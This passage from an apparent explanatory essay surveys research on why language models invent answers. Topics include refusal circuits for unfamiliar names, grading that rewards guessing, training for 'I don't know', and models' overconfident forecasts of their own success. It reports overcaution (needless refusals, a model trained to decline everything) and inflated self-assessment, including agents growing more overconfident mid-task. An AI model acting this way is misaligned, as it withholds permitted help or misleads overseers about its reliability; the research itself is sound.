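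Karpathy's name was familiar enough to switch off the model's refusal, but the model could not supply the fact the user wanted. Once the refusal is off, the model has to answer, and it writes whatever is most plausible. A question about a half-known person can therefore be more likely to get a false answer than one about an invented person.

### Recognising a name and recalling facts

Anthropic's study built on an earlier one of smaller models. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's internal state into many components, only a few of which are active at any moment. They asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong.

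Some components were active almost only for known items and others almost only for unknown ones. In the smaller model, one responded to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelled "Michael Joordan". The same two components distinguished the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" from an invented "Turquoise Submarine", so they can also detect an unfamiliar combination of familiar words.

Strengthening the "unknown" component made the smaller Gemma model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown items, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" component made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

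Ferrando and colleagues found these components with tools built for a version of Gemma that had only been pre-trained, yet the components controlled refusals in the chat version. Apparently, pre-training alone produced the signal, and post-training connected it to refusal.

This experiment counted an item as known if the model could recall facts about it, so it could not show whether the signal reflects the name or the facts. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured the two separately in four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The test used 42 famous, 42 real but obscure and 42 invented athletes, and the same numbers of cities, writers and musicians. The famous athletes included the footballer Robert Lewandowski, and the invented names were like "Roman Lewandowicz".

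Brzezinka read each model's internal state before it began its answer, and trained a simple classifier on those states to separate famous names from invented ones. The classifier scored between 0.99 and 1.00 for every model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even the smallest model therefore contained nearly all the information needed to recognise a famous name, even though its answers about famous athletes were much worse.

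| Parameters | Famous athletes described correctly every time (of 42) | With lenient grading |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5 billion | 2 | 16 |
| 7 billion | 10 | 24 |
| 11 billion | 19 | 33 |

When the small models failed, they mostly identified the person correctly but added invented achievements, such as a world championship that Lewandowski never won. The strict grading also counted some answers as wrong only because they had been cut short, so the lenient figures are probably fairer. Under both gradings, factual accuracy improved steadily with model size, while recognition was already nearly perfect.

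Despite this recognition, the models hardly ever declined to answer or hedged. Of 2,520 answers about athletes, two were refusals and one was hedged. Invented athletes were the subject of 840 answers, so at least 837 answers made direct claims about people who do not exist. The prompt asked for a one-sentence answer and did not mention declining, which probably discouraged refusals. Still, a program that read the models' internal state could have flagged nearly all of these answers in advance.

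Among the famous athletes, the measures that separated known from invented names so well did not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones. Asking the model the same question five times and checking whether the answers agreed in meaning worked better, scoring up to 0.87. A familiar name suggests that the model has read about Jordan, but it is only weak evidence that the model will get his scoring record right.

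The missing fact may even be stored in the model. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) argues that models often fail to recall facts they have stored, and that reasoning before answering helps them recall more. In some cases a model could pick the right answer from a list but not produce it unaided. The paper compares this to having a word on the tip of the tongue, and to the feeling of knowing, in which people correctly predict that they would recognise an answer they cannot recall. A person in that position can ask for a moment to think, but in Claude's case, recognising Karpathy's name led straight to an answer.

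Whether a model declines also depends on the kind of fact the user asks for. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 kinds of fact, using 3,000 questions about invented companies, buildings, stars and other subjects. Some kinds are close to linear, meaning that one formula, o = Ws + b, roughly converts the numbers that stand for any subject s into the numbers for its answer o. For landmarks and their countries, the formula works well even on landmarks it was not fitted to. It works less well for companies and their chief executives.

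In four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the better the formula worked for a kind of fact, the more often the models answered instead of declining (correlations of 0.58 to 0.84). Lu and colleagues suggest that a model can apply such a formula to any name, including an invented one, and so can always produce a plausible answer. One model placed the nonexistent Tedoso Hall in the United States. The evidence is only a correlation, and a simpler factor may contribute. "United States" is a good guess for the location of any building with an English name, but no name is a good guess for the chief executive of an unknown company.

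### An early push to answer and a late correction

A question can also be unanswerable even when every name in it is familiar. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied three kinds of unanswerable questions: those with no definite answer, those about a passage that does not contain the answer, and those that need several documents, one of which is missing. They mixed these with answerable questions and gave the mixture to ten models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families, each with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

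Nguyen and colleagues compared the scores of the tokens that could open a model's reply. They took the highest score among tokens that begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that begin a refusal:

Δ = z(answer) − z(refusal).

For Jordan, "Basketball" should score far above "I" (as in "I don't know"), so Δ is positive. For Batkin, Δ should be negative. The sign of Δ matched what the models went on to write in 97.6% of cases.

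Δ is also approximately a sum of contributions from the components in a model's layers, so the researchers could look for the ones that matter. They gave each component a dial that could turn its output down, and trained the dials to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then added pressure to open every dial in one run and to close every dial in another. Most dials followed the pressure. Components whose dials stayed open despite pressure to close promoted answering, and those whose dials stayed closed despite pressure to open promoted abstention. Together, these components made up between 2.0% and 11.8% of a model's total, with a median of 5.2%.

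The components that promote answering tend to come in earlier layers. Support for an answer builds up over roughly the first 80% of the network, even when the model ends up declining, and the components that promote abstention then counteract it. Their effect is often too weak, and the models favored answering about 30% of the unanswerable questions.

Nguyen and colleagues then multiplied the output of one group of components or the other. At factors of up to three, this reduced one kind of mistake but increased another.

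| | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged models | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Abstention components strengthened | 19.7% | 41.5% |
| Answering components strengthened | 41.8% | 21.0% |

Strengthening the answering components by a factor of ten or more almost eliminated needless refusals, but strengthening the abstention components that much never eliminated false answers, and a factor of 1,000 did hardly more than a factor of 100. The effect levels off because the model rescales its internal list of numbers to a standard size before the next layer uses it. Once one component's output is far larger than everything else in the list, increasing it further changes nothing. At that point the later layers receive almost nothing except the abstention signal, yet some models still answer some of the questions. The abstention components can overcome a weak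 tendency to answer, but they cannot guarantee a refusal.

In Anthropic's account, the model refuses by default and recognition overrides the refusal, while in this one the push to answer comes first. The two may be compatible, since Claude also had parts that pushed it to name some sport in the question about Batkin, but the refusal outweighed them. However, the studies used different models and methods, and a missing paragraph in a passage is a different problem from an unknown name, so it is too early to conclude that they describe the same mechanism.

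The researchers also trained a small program to read the individual components and decide whether the model should answer. It was right 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points better than the models' own preference. Needless refusals fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. If half of the questions were answerable, as the published averages imply, false answers fell only from 29.6% to about 25%, so most of the improvement came from fewer needless refusals.

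### Facts that appear only once

Language models start inventing fluent answers during pre-training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech (2025), explains why some of this is unavoidable at that stage. It compares writing a valid statement with the apparently easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid, and proves that a model that would fail at judging must also fail at writing.

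Suppose that Batkin is a real person whose birthday appears nowhere in the training data. Of the 365 statements that could give his birthday, one is true and 364 are false. A model with no information gives each of them a probability of 1/365. The proof turns this model into a judge by calling a statement valid if its probability is above 1/364, one divided by the number of false statements. The judge then faces a test in which half the statements are true and half are random false ones. No date reaches the threshold, so it rejects everything and is wrong about the true half, an error rate of 50%. The theorem is

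writing errors ≥ 2 × judging errors − V/E − δ,

where V and E are the numbers of valid and false statements, and δ measures how badly the model is calibrated at the threshold, which is zero here. The right-hand side is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. If the model names a date at random, it is in fact wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.7%. Jordan's birthday is on so many web pages that the model gives one date nearly all the probability. The judge makes no mistakes, and the theorem no longer requires any errors.

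A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no false statements, but it would predict text very badly, and its calibration error, δ, would be large. Pre-training keeps δ small, because a model whose probabilities were systematically too high or too low at the threshold could predict better by rescaling them. Kalai and colleagues therefore regard errors as inevitable only for models that have had no training after pre-training. Other systems can avoid inventing answers, for example a program that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database and declines all others.

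Most real people are less familiar to a model than Jordan but more familiar than Batkin, and may appear in the training data only once, for example in an obituary. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a pre-trained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species she has seen only once, her next sighting has about a 20% chance of being a new species. Similarly, the share of facts that appear once in the data estimates how often people will ask for facts that do not appear at all. The prediction applies to facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. Models rarely get the capital of a country wrong, because every capital appears in the data many times.

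Adam Kalai asked DeepSeek-V3 for his own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong. Repeating the question would have exposed this mistake because the dates differed, but it would not have exposed many of the wrong answers about the car wash.

### Why tests reward a guess

Post-training could teach a model to decline in all such cases, but most tests give developers a reason not to. If a right answer scores one point and anything else, including "I don't know", scores zero, a guess with probability p of being right scores p on average. However uncertain the model is, some answer always has at least a small chance of being right, so declining is never the best choice. For example, a model that guesses "basketball" for every unknown athlete will sometimes score a point that it would have missed by declining.

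Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks grade answers only as right or wrong. The tenth gives partial credit but may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer with invented details. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper published in Nature, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of those answers wrong, while GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors.

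The remedy is to subtract points for mistakes. With a penalty of k points for a wrong answer, answering pays only when p is above k/(1 + k), which is 75% for k = 3. A model that is 80% sure should answer, because it gains 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points on average. At 70% it should decline, because it would lose 0.2. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its own formula yields 3.)

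A penalty for wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose a cautious model answers 60 of 100 questions, gets 54 right, and declines the rest. A second model gives the same 60 answers but also guesses on the other 40, getting 8 of them right. If only correct answers count, the second model scores higher, 62 to 54. If each wrong answer also loses 3 points (k = 3), the cautious model scores 54 − 18 = 36 and the second scores 62 − 114 = −52.

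Penalties of this kind are an old idea, and some school and university entrance exams have used them. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself, and doing so in the main benchmarks rather than in separate tests for made-up answers, which developers can ignore. A model could then guess when the penalty for a mistake is small and decline to answer when it is large.

They also showed how ordinary grading discourages a remedy that works. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered the 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, and declined to answer when the two answers disagreed. All four made fewer errors, but their accuracy also fell because some of the discarded answers were right, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change.

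The proof shows which behaviour the tests reward, but not how much of today's guessing they cause, because developers also train models on people's preferences and on their own private tests, and could accept a lower score.

### How well models know what they know

A penalty is useful only if the model can at least roughly estimate p. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported early evidence that language models could largely predict whether they knew the answer to a question. The researchers also had models judge their own proposed answers as true or false, and used the probability a model gave to "True" as a measure of its confidence.

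Since then, researchers have found some of the internal signals behind this ability and changed models' answers by altering them, as in the experiments on Jordan and Batkin. They also found that the ability has separate parts, since a model can recognise a name almost perfectly and still have little information about whether the next fact it states is right.

Kadavath's measure is still in use, and it works better on some questions than on others. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, applied it to Qwen3-14B. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the right one had the higher confidence 78% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, but only 65% on NQ-Open, another set of short factual questions. Guessing would give 50%.

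A model's statements about its knowledge can also differ from what its internal state contains. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) notes that models sometimes claim knowledge they lack and sometimes deny knowledge they have. Lindsey planted concepts in the internal states of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which newer models have since replaced. Even with the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the planted concept only about 20% of the time.

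### Rewarding "I don't know"

If tests and training reward guessing, developers can try rewarding models for saying they don't know. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. A right answer scored 1, a wrong answer −1, and "I don't know" an amount r that the researchers varied. Under this scoring, answering has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only when the probability of being right is above (1 + r)/2, which is 65% for r = 0.3.

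| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B before training | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% |
| Qwen-3-4B, r = 0.3 | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |
| Granite-3.3-2B before training | 44.8% | 48.6% | 6.6% |
| Granite-3.3-2B, r = 0 | 15.0% | 6.0% | 78.0% |
| Granite-3.3-2B, r = 0.3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

Qwen lost about one right answer for every wrong answer it avoided. Whether that is worth it depends on k, the penalty for a wrong answer. Its score per 100 questions hardly changes when k = 1 (from 38.1 to 37.7), but rises from −16.5 to 17.1 when k = 3. The test set had only about 100 questions, so each percentage could be off by as much as ten points.

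Granite learned to decline everything, which may be close to the best policy under the reward rather than a failure of training. Before training, 48% of its answers were right, well below the 65% above which answering earns more reward than declining. With only 48% right, a model that cannot distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones does best by never answering. But Granite could partly distinguish them, since 71% of the few answers it still gave at r = 0 were right.

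On mathematics problems without answer options, the same training did not make Granite abstain. This kind of training strengthens responses the model already gives occasionally, and Granite had replied "I don't know" to only 0.03% of the problems. When Jha and colleagues first trained it on examples in which 30% of the answers were "I don't know", it declined 39% of the problems, got 35% right and got 26% wrong. The version that never declined got 66% right and 34% wrong, so the version that abstained made 8 fewer mistakes per 100 problems but also gave 31 fewer right answers.

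Terven and colleagues had a related difficulty when training Qwen3-14B. They compared eight responses to the same question, or two groups of four in one version, and rewarded those that scored above the others. If all of the responses are attempts to answer, a higher penalty threshold lowers every score equally, so the differences between them don't change. The model can learn from the threshold only when some of the responses are refusals. None of the changes they tried gave a clear improvement across three training runs.

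A separate checker, a second copy of the model trained to predict whether an answer was right, worked better. The system showed an answer only if the checker's confidence was high enough. On TriviaQA, the system answered 30.9% of the questions with the checker, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. With Kadavath's measure instead, adjusted for calibration, it answered 20.2% of the questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong.

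The cost in right answers is clearer from a comparison with the original model, which simply received the threshold in its prompt. Per 100 questions, it gave about 45 right and 34 wrong answers. The system with the checker gave about 26 right and 4 or 5 wrong. (The automatic grading rejected some correct answers because of their wording, so the true numbers of mistakes are lower.)

On NQ-Open, the checker again beat Kadavath's measure on average, but the system would have scored higher by declining every question. Terven and colleagues had trained and calibrated the checker only on trivia, and its confidence scores were not reliable enough on questions from another source.

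### Questions with nothing unfamiliar in them

Unlike a question about Michael Batkin, the car wash question mentions only familiar things, such as cars, washing and a distance of 50 metres, so it does not activate a signal for unknown names. If Claude's default refusal works the same way for everyday questions, the familiar subject will switch it off at once, and rightly, because the model has learned a great deal about cars. Invented idioms are closer to invented names, since the signal that responded to "Turquoise Submarine" might also respond to an unknown saying made of common words.

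Facts that appear only once cannot explain the car wash mistake either. Many sentences imply that a car must be present to be washed or fitted with new tyres, and that a person must be present for a haircut. Kalai and colleagues expect models to learn recurring patterns well, such as those of grammar, spelling and politeness. Models have learned the English pattern of thanking people for offers so well that they also follow it when an Iranian taxi driver offers a free ride only out of politeness.

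Their theory also allows for other causes of error. A model may represent a problem badly, as when tokens hide the letters of a word. Or a question may be unlike those in the training data, such as their example of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. The car wash question fits this second description, since few people had ever asked whether to walk to a car wash. But models answer many unusual questions well, and the description does not predict which ones they will get wrong.

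The theorem about judging and writing also applies to common sense, but it explains less there. The judge in the proof is made from the same probabilities the model uses to write. For a car wash 100 metres away, Qwen3-4B gave "walk" about a million times the probability of "drive", so this judge would approve the wrong answer. Yet models that recommend walking can usually work out what is wrong when someone asks how the car will get washed. The theorem cannot explain why a different question leads them to the right answer.

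*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses that difference to distinguish two kinds of mistake. If a model corrects its answer when someone rephrases the question without changing its meaning, it already had access to the knowledge, and the paper calls the mistake a semantic illusion. If the model makes the mistake however the question is worded, the paper calls it a confabulation. No rewording of the question about Batkin will produce his sport. Many failures of common sense look more like illusions, such as the easy puzzles that models solved more often when the chameleons in them were replaced with football fans. The hints and follow-up questions in the car wash experiments are weaker evidence, because they did more than rephrase the question.

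Penalties for wrong answers would do little to prevent such mistakes, because they discourage a model from answering when it is unsure, and Qwen3-4B was confident. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses k points, answering has a positive expected score whenever the odds of being right, p/(1 − p), are greater than k. If Qwen3-4B's probabilities were its confidence, it would keep recommending walking until k reached about a million.

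"I don't know" is the best possible reply to the question about Batkin, but the owner of a dirty car needs to be told to drive, so even a successful refusal would be a poor result there. When a question asks for a plan, declining is right only if no plan can work, as with the sand in the open funnel. In those cases several models noticed the problem early and then calculated the number of trips anyway. This resembles the late correction that Nguyen and colleagues found with questions that had missing information, though they did not examine how models handle impossible plans.

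A model about to recommend walking may therefore get no warning from an unfamiliar name or from low confidence. It could still be cautious if it had information about the kinds of questions it tends to get wrong.

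## Models asked to predict where they will fail

A language model can be asked whether an answer is right, whether it will succeed at a task, and which kinds of task it does badly. A translator can ask the same questions about her own work, and she can judge one well and another badly. Rereading a sentence helps her judge whether it is right, but she can only find out that she is worse at legal texts than at novels by comparing her results over many jobs.

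Psychologists call knowledge of one's own thinking metacognition. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the research on language models and found no agreed definition and conflicting results. Some studies report behaviour that resembles human self-reflection, while others conclude that models are still far from judging their own answers well. The studies may disagree partly because they test different things. For example, the experiments with unfamiliar names tested single answers, and a model could do well on them without any information about its weak areas.

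### Forecasts before and during a task

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models for the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks. The models then attempted the tasks separately. The researchers turned reasoning off because a model could otherwise have solved the task in its hidden reasoning and reported the result as a forecast.

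Every model overestimated how many tasks it would solve. Most still did better than chance at giving higher probabilities to the tasks they could solve than to the ones they couldn't. More capable Claude models overestimated themselves less and were better at telling which tasks they could solve, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

In a second experiment, wrong forecasts cost money. The model received nine offers of work, one after another, each for a programming task. If it accepted, it earned $1 for a working program and lost $1 for a faulty one. It could see all its earlier decisions and results. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. If it accepts a share h of the tasks it can solve and a share f of those it can't, its average profit per offer is

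h/2 − f/2.

A model that accepts every offer has h = f = 1 and earns nothing, while one that accepts exactly the tasks it can do earns 50 cents per offer.

GPT-4.1 kept accepting about as many offers as at the start and earned almost nothing. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half, and its profits rose, although it became no better at telling which tasks it would fail. Presumably it had always given those tasks lower estimates of success, but at first even those estimates were high enough for it to accept. Other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn more. But even after nine offers, every model still predicted success more than half the time.

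The models' choices were reasonable given their estimates. A model that estimates an 80% chance of success should accept an offer, but if the true chance is 40%, it loses 20 cents on average. The models were also somewhat averse to risk, so a small fall in Sonnet 3.5's estimates led it to decline many more offers.

Barkan and colleagues then followed ten OpenAI and Claude models through 499 longer tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which require repairs to real software. A model could use its tools up to 70 times per task and gave a new forecast of its success after each use. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, although learning more about a problem should improve the forecasts. Their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they went on to solve, which at first made the forecasts more informative. Later, it also rose gradually on the tasks they went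 on to fail, and by the late steps the forecasts distinguished solved tasks from failed ones less well than at the start.

GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten models, instead became much less overconfident, and most of the OpenAI models got somewhat better at telling success from failure. Several Sonnet models also improved when the researchers asked them to reflect on the work they had submitted. Reasoning models did no better than the others. The drift in the Sonnet models is a bad sign for work that lasts weeks, such as running a shop, where an agent reads its own earlier messages about how well things are going.

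The newest models in these experiments were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In October 2026, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary found the same overconfidence in three open models (*Blind Spots*). Their tasks require typing commands into a computer terminal, for example to configure a server or process data. Each model forecast its chance of success from the task description alone. Each forecast in the table is the sum of the success rate and the gap reported in the paper.

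| Model | Solved, easier set | Forecast | Gap | Solved, harder set | Forecast | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 13 points | 62% | 77% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 22 points | 32% | 56% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 38 points | 22% | 63% | 41 points |

All three models forecast fewer successes on the harder set, but their actual successes fell by more. Qwen3.5-9B forecast more successes than Tmax-9B on both sets, although it had far fewer. Tmax-9B is Qwen3.5-9B with further training on terminal tasks, so the training improved the model's results much more than it changed its forecasts.

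On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, close to its forecast, while Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32. Both models may have estimated from the task's description whether a competent program could do it, without taking their own abilities into account.

### Which of two kinds of task is harder

*Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (Kim and Moon, 2026) tested whether 33 vision-language models, which answer questions about images, have information about their weak areas. Of these, 27 were open models with 2 to 31 billion parameters, and six were proprietary: Gemini 3.8 Flash from Google, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 from Anthropic, and GPT-5-mini, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra from OpenAI.

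The researchers sorted 12,855 questions from existing tests into 13 kinds, such as counting objects, reading text, finding a small detail in a large picture and solving a geometry problem from a diagram. Before a model answered any of the questions, the researchers described one kind to it in a sentence, showed it two examples with their images, and asked what percentage of 100 new questions of that kind it would get right. They asked this in three wordings and averaged the replies. They scored the forecasts only on the 11 kinds where the underlying tests ranked the models consistently enough.

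Of the 26 open models that followed the required format, 23 overestimated their accuracy. On average, the 26 models forecast 84% and achieved 72%. The strongest proprietary models underestimated their accuracy, Gemini 3.8 Flash by 12 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 18. Overconfidence is therefore not inherent to language models.

Kim and Moon then compared the kinds in pairs. They counted a model as right about a pair if it gave the lower forecast to the kind on which it was less accurate, and they gave more weight to pairs with a larger difference in accuracy. The open models' forecasts identified the harder kind 52% of the time, hardly better than chance. Predictions based on the average accuracy of the other open models identified it 94% of the time, and no open model's own forecasts did as well.

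The 52% depends somewhat on the examples in the prompt, and with other examples the figure was between 58% and 68%. The comparison with 94% is also demanding, because that average comes from the graded answers of two dozen other models, and the forecasting model has never seen those answers. The average mainly reflects that whatever is hard for one model is usually hard for all of them.

The open models predicted that they would score 7 points higher on tasks that need reasoning, such as visual mathematics, than on tasks that mostly need careful looking, but they scored 10 points higher on the looking tasks. When the researchers asked directly which of two kinds of task a model would do better on, only 42% of the choices were right, and two thirds of all replies named the kind that came first in the prompt. Three Mistral models often predicted 0%, in many cases adding that they could not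 process images, although they had just been given some.

The models did slightly better when the question was not about them. When asked to forecast the accuracy of "a typical vision-language model", they picked the kind that was harder for them 59% of the time, compared with 52% when asked about their own accuracy. They had some information about what is difficult for models but did not fully apply it to themselves.

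Forecasts were no better for crowded or damaged images. As the number of objects to count in a photograph rose, every open model's accuracy fell further than the model had predicted, and 22 of the 27 predicted they would count 21 to 50 objects almost as well as one to three. For blurred or partly covered images, most predicted too large a fall, often to zero, even though a model that can see nothing still gets some multiple-choice questions right by guessing. GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 made much more accurate forecasts for such images, though still slightly worse than a forecast based on the other models' average.

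### Separating shared difficulty from a model's own weaknesses

An accurate average forecast can hide errors on individual kinds, as it did for GPT-6.1 Terra. The model forecast 86% over the 11 kinds and achieved 87%, because its errors on different kinds cancelled out. It forecast its lowest score for finding small details in large pictures, where it was right 94% of the time.

The open models average about 66% on those pictures, below their overall 72%, so the task is fairly hard for models in general, though it is one of Terra's strengths. Terra could have forecast a low score from this general difficulty alone, without any information about itself. Its forecasts would be evidence of self-knowledge only if they were higher where Terra beats the usual pattern and lower where it does worse.

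Kim and Moon measure this with two straight-line fits over the 11 kinds. Let R be the other models' average accuracy on a kind, y the model's own accuracy and p its forecast:

y = α + βR + e

p = α′ + β′R + d.

The remainder e is positive where the model does better than general difficulty suggests, and d is positive where the model expects to do better than that. The score is the correlation between d and e. A model scores zero if it gives the same forecast for every kind or if its forecasts only follow general difficulty.

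GLM-4.6V-Flash, a typical open model, reads text 6 points better than the fit predicts, and its forecast is also 13 points higher than the fit predicts, so the forecast is informative there. On small details it does 8 points better than predicted, but its forecast is 4 points lower. Its score over all 11 kinds is +0.33. The open models averaged +0.12, with a plausible range from −0.03 to +0.28, so their forecasts may carry no information about their particular strengths. Terra scored −0.45. With only 11 kinds, chance can change a single model's score a lot, but Terra's forecasts clearly gave no useful information about its particular strengths.

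General difficulty accounts for 44% of the variation in the open models' accuracy, and each model's overall ability accounts for 36%. Most of the remaining 20% comes from the strengths and weaknesses of particular models.

### What past results teach a model

Kim and Moon gave the models a chance to learn from their past results by adding 15 earlier questions of the same kind to the prompt, with the model's answers and whether each was right. The average error of the forecasts fell from 22 points to 12. Using the share of right answers in the record as the forecast would have reduced it to about 9. When the record left out which answers were right, the error fell only to 19 points, so seeing their own answers alone did little to help the models estimate how well they had done. The models also treated another model's record as their own and moved their forecasts towards it.

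Such a record covers only kinds of task the model has already tried. To see whether a model could learn to predict its weaknesses on new kinds of task, the researchers trained three models to forecast their own accuracy and tested them on kinds left out of the training. As a control, they trained each model the same way on a different model's results.

| Model | Forecast minus accuracy, untrained | Trained on own results | Trained on another model's | Harder of two kinds picked: untrained / own / other |
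|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +15.6 | +2.3 | −7.5 | 48% / 53% / 61% |
| Gemma-4-31B | +12.8 | −0.9 | −9.1 | 57% / 48% / 63% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | +14.8 | +0.2 | +7.6 | 50% / 68% / 52% |

Training models on their own results almost eliminated the overestimation. This effect depended on whose results were used. In the control, models trained on a weaker model's results came to underestimate their performance, and the one trained on a stronger model's results still overestimated it. But the models learned only their general level of performance. The last column shows how often they correctly predicted which of two unfamiliar kinds of task would be harder for them. Training on their own results gave no consistent advantage in these predictions, while the other models' average was right in 94% to 96% of the same cases.

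The training still had some practical value, since it could help a model decide which kinds of question to pass to a stronger system first. On a scale where a random order scores 0 and the best order scores 1, the three models' average score rose from 0.10 to 0.59. Training on another model's results raised it to 0.49, so most of the gain came from learning what is hard for models generally. Ranking the kinds of question by other models' average accuracy scored about 0.84. A company deciding which questions to pass on would therefore do better to look up how similar models perform than to ask its own model.

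### Probabilities that reveal weak areas

Kim and Moon did find information about particular weaknesses, but only once a model had started to answer. They let each model answer five questions of a kind, without telling it whether it was right, and recorded the probability it gave to its own reply. For a reply of n tokens, this is the geometric mean

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n),

which keeps long replies from scoring lower merely because they have more tokens. They averaged it over the five replies and correlated it with the model's particular strengths and weaknesses, just as they had done with the forecasts.

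| | Forecast before answering | Probability, five questions | Probability, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 open models (average) | +0.12 | +0.26 | +0.36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.78 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | −0.45 | +0.16 | +0.49 |

With five questions, the score was above zero for 23 of the 26 open models. The same calculation with other models' probabilities gave −0.01, so differences in question difficulty alone do not explain the result. When the researchers asked the models, right after each answer, how likely it was to be correct, the stated confidence scored only +0.13. The probabilities therefore contained information that was missing from the models' stated confidence.

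The experiments largely support the claim that a model does not know its weaknesses, if that means it cannot state them. But they also show that something in the model varies with those weaknesses, at least once it has started answering. The researchers looked for the same information in three models' internal states before they started answering. They found no sign of it that was specific to the model, but had too little data to rule it out.

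On a weaker reading, the result shows only that a program can find a model's weak areas by reading its probabilities, even if the model can't use that information itself. Kim and Moon tried to get a model to report this signal by training Qwen3.5-9B to forecast its accuracy after seeing five of its own ungraded answers. This helped it forecast its accuracy on damaged images, but a different model trained to read the same answers did about as well. It didn't help either model forecast accuracy on different kinds of task. It is still unknown whether a model can report more about itself than an observer could work out.

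The signal is also weak for practical purposes. Using the probabilities to choose which questions to pass on scored 0.11 with five questions of each kind and 0.22 with all of them, far below the 0.84 scored by using other models' results. Models are also sometimes confident in their wrong answers. Qwen3-4B, for example, was almost certain about walking to the car wash. The method could flag hidden requirements as a weak area only if the model were generally less sure on such questions than on others, which nobody has tested.

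### Training a model to judge what it knows

Researchers have had more success teaching models to judge whether they know single facts. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked a model trivia questions and, in separate conversations, whether it knew the answers. Simply counting how often its yes or no matched its performance is misleading. Gemini 3 Flash's replies matched on 90.7% of the questions, but it answered 92.7% correctly, so it would have matched more often by always replying yes.

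Park and colleagues therefore used a measure from psychology:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F).

The score d′ is Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F). H is the share of correctly answered questions for which the model claimed to know the answer, and F is the same share among the questions it got wrong. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A model that always claims to know the answer gains no advantage, because H and F are then equal. According to the published figures, GPT-5.2 claimed to know the answer to 95% of the questions it got right, but also to 77% of those it got wrong, which gives a d′ of 0.94. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.68. Park and colleagues regard a d′ of about 1 as moderate and 2.5 as close to perfect.

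To improve this score, the researchers made many copies of a small model with slight random changes to its parameters, tested every copy, and shifted the model towards the changes in the best ones. A copy got 2 points for a right answer it claimed to know, 0 for a wrong answer it claimed to know, and 1 for any answer it said it did not know, whether right or wrong. If the reward had been for honesty alone, a model could have scored perfectly by answering everything wrong and saying it did not know.

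The training raised d′ from 0.29 to 1.02 for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, slightly above the proprietary models, although the Qwen model answered far fewer questions correctly. The improvement also carried over to an instruction that was not used in training. When Park and colleagues told the same model to write "I don't know" where appropriate, whether it answered or abstained matched its performance 78% of the time, up from 60%.

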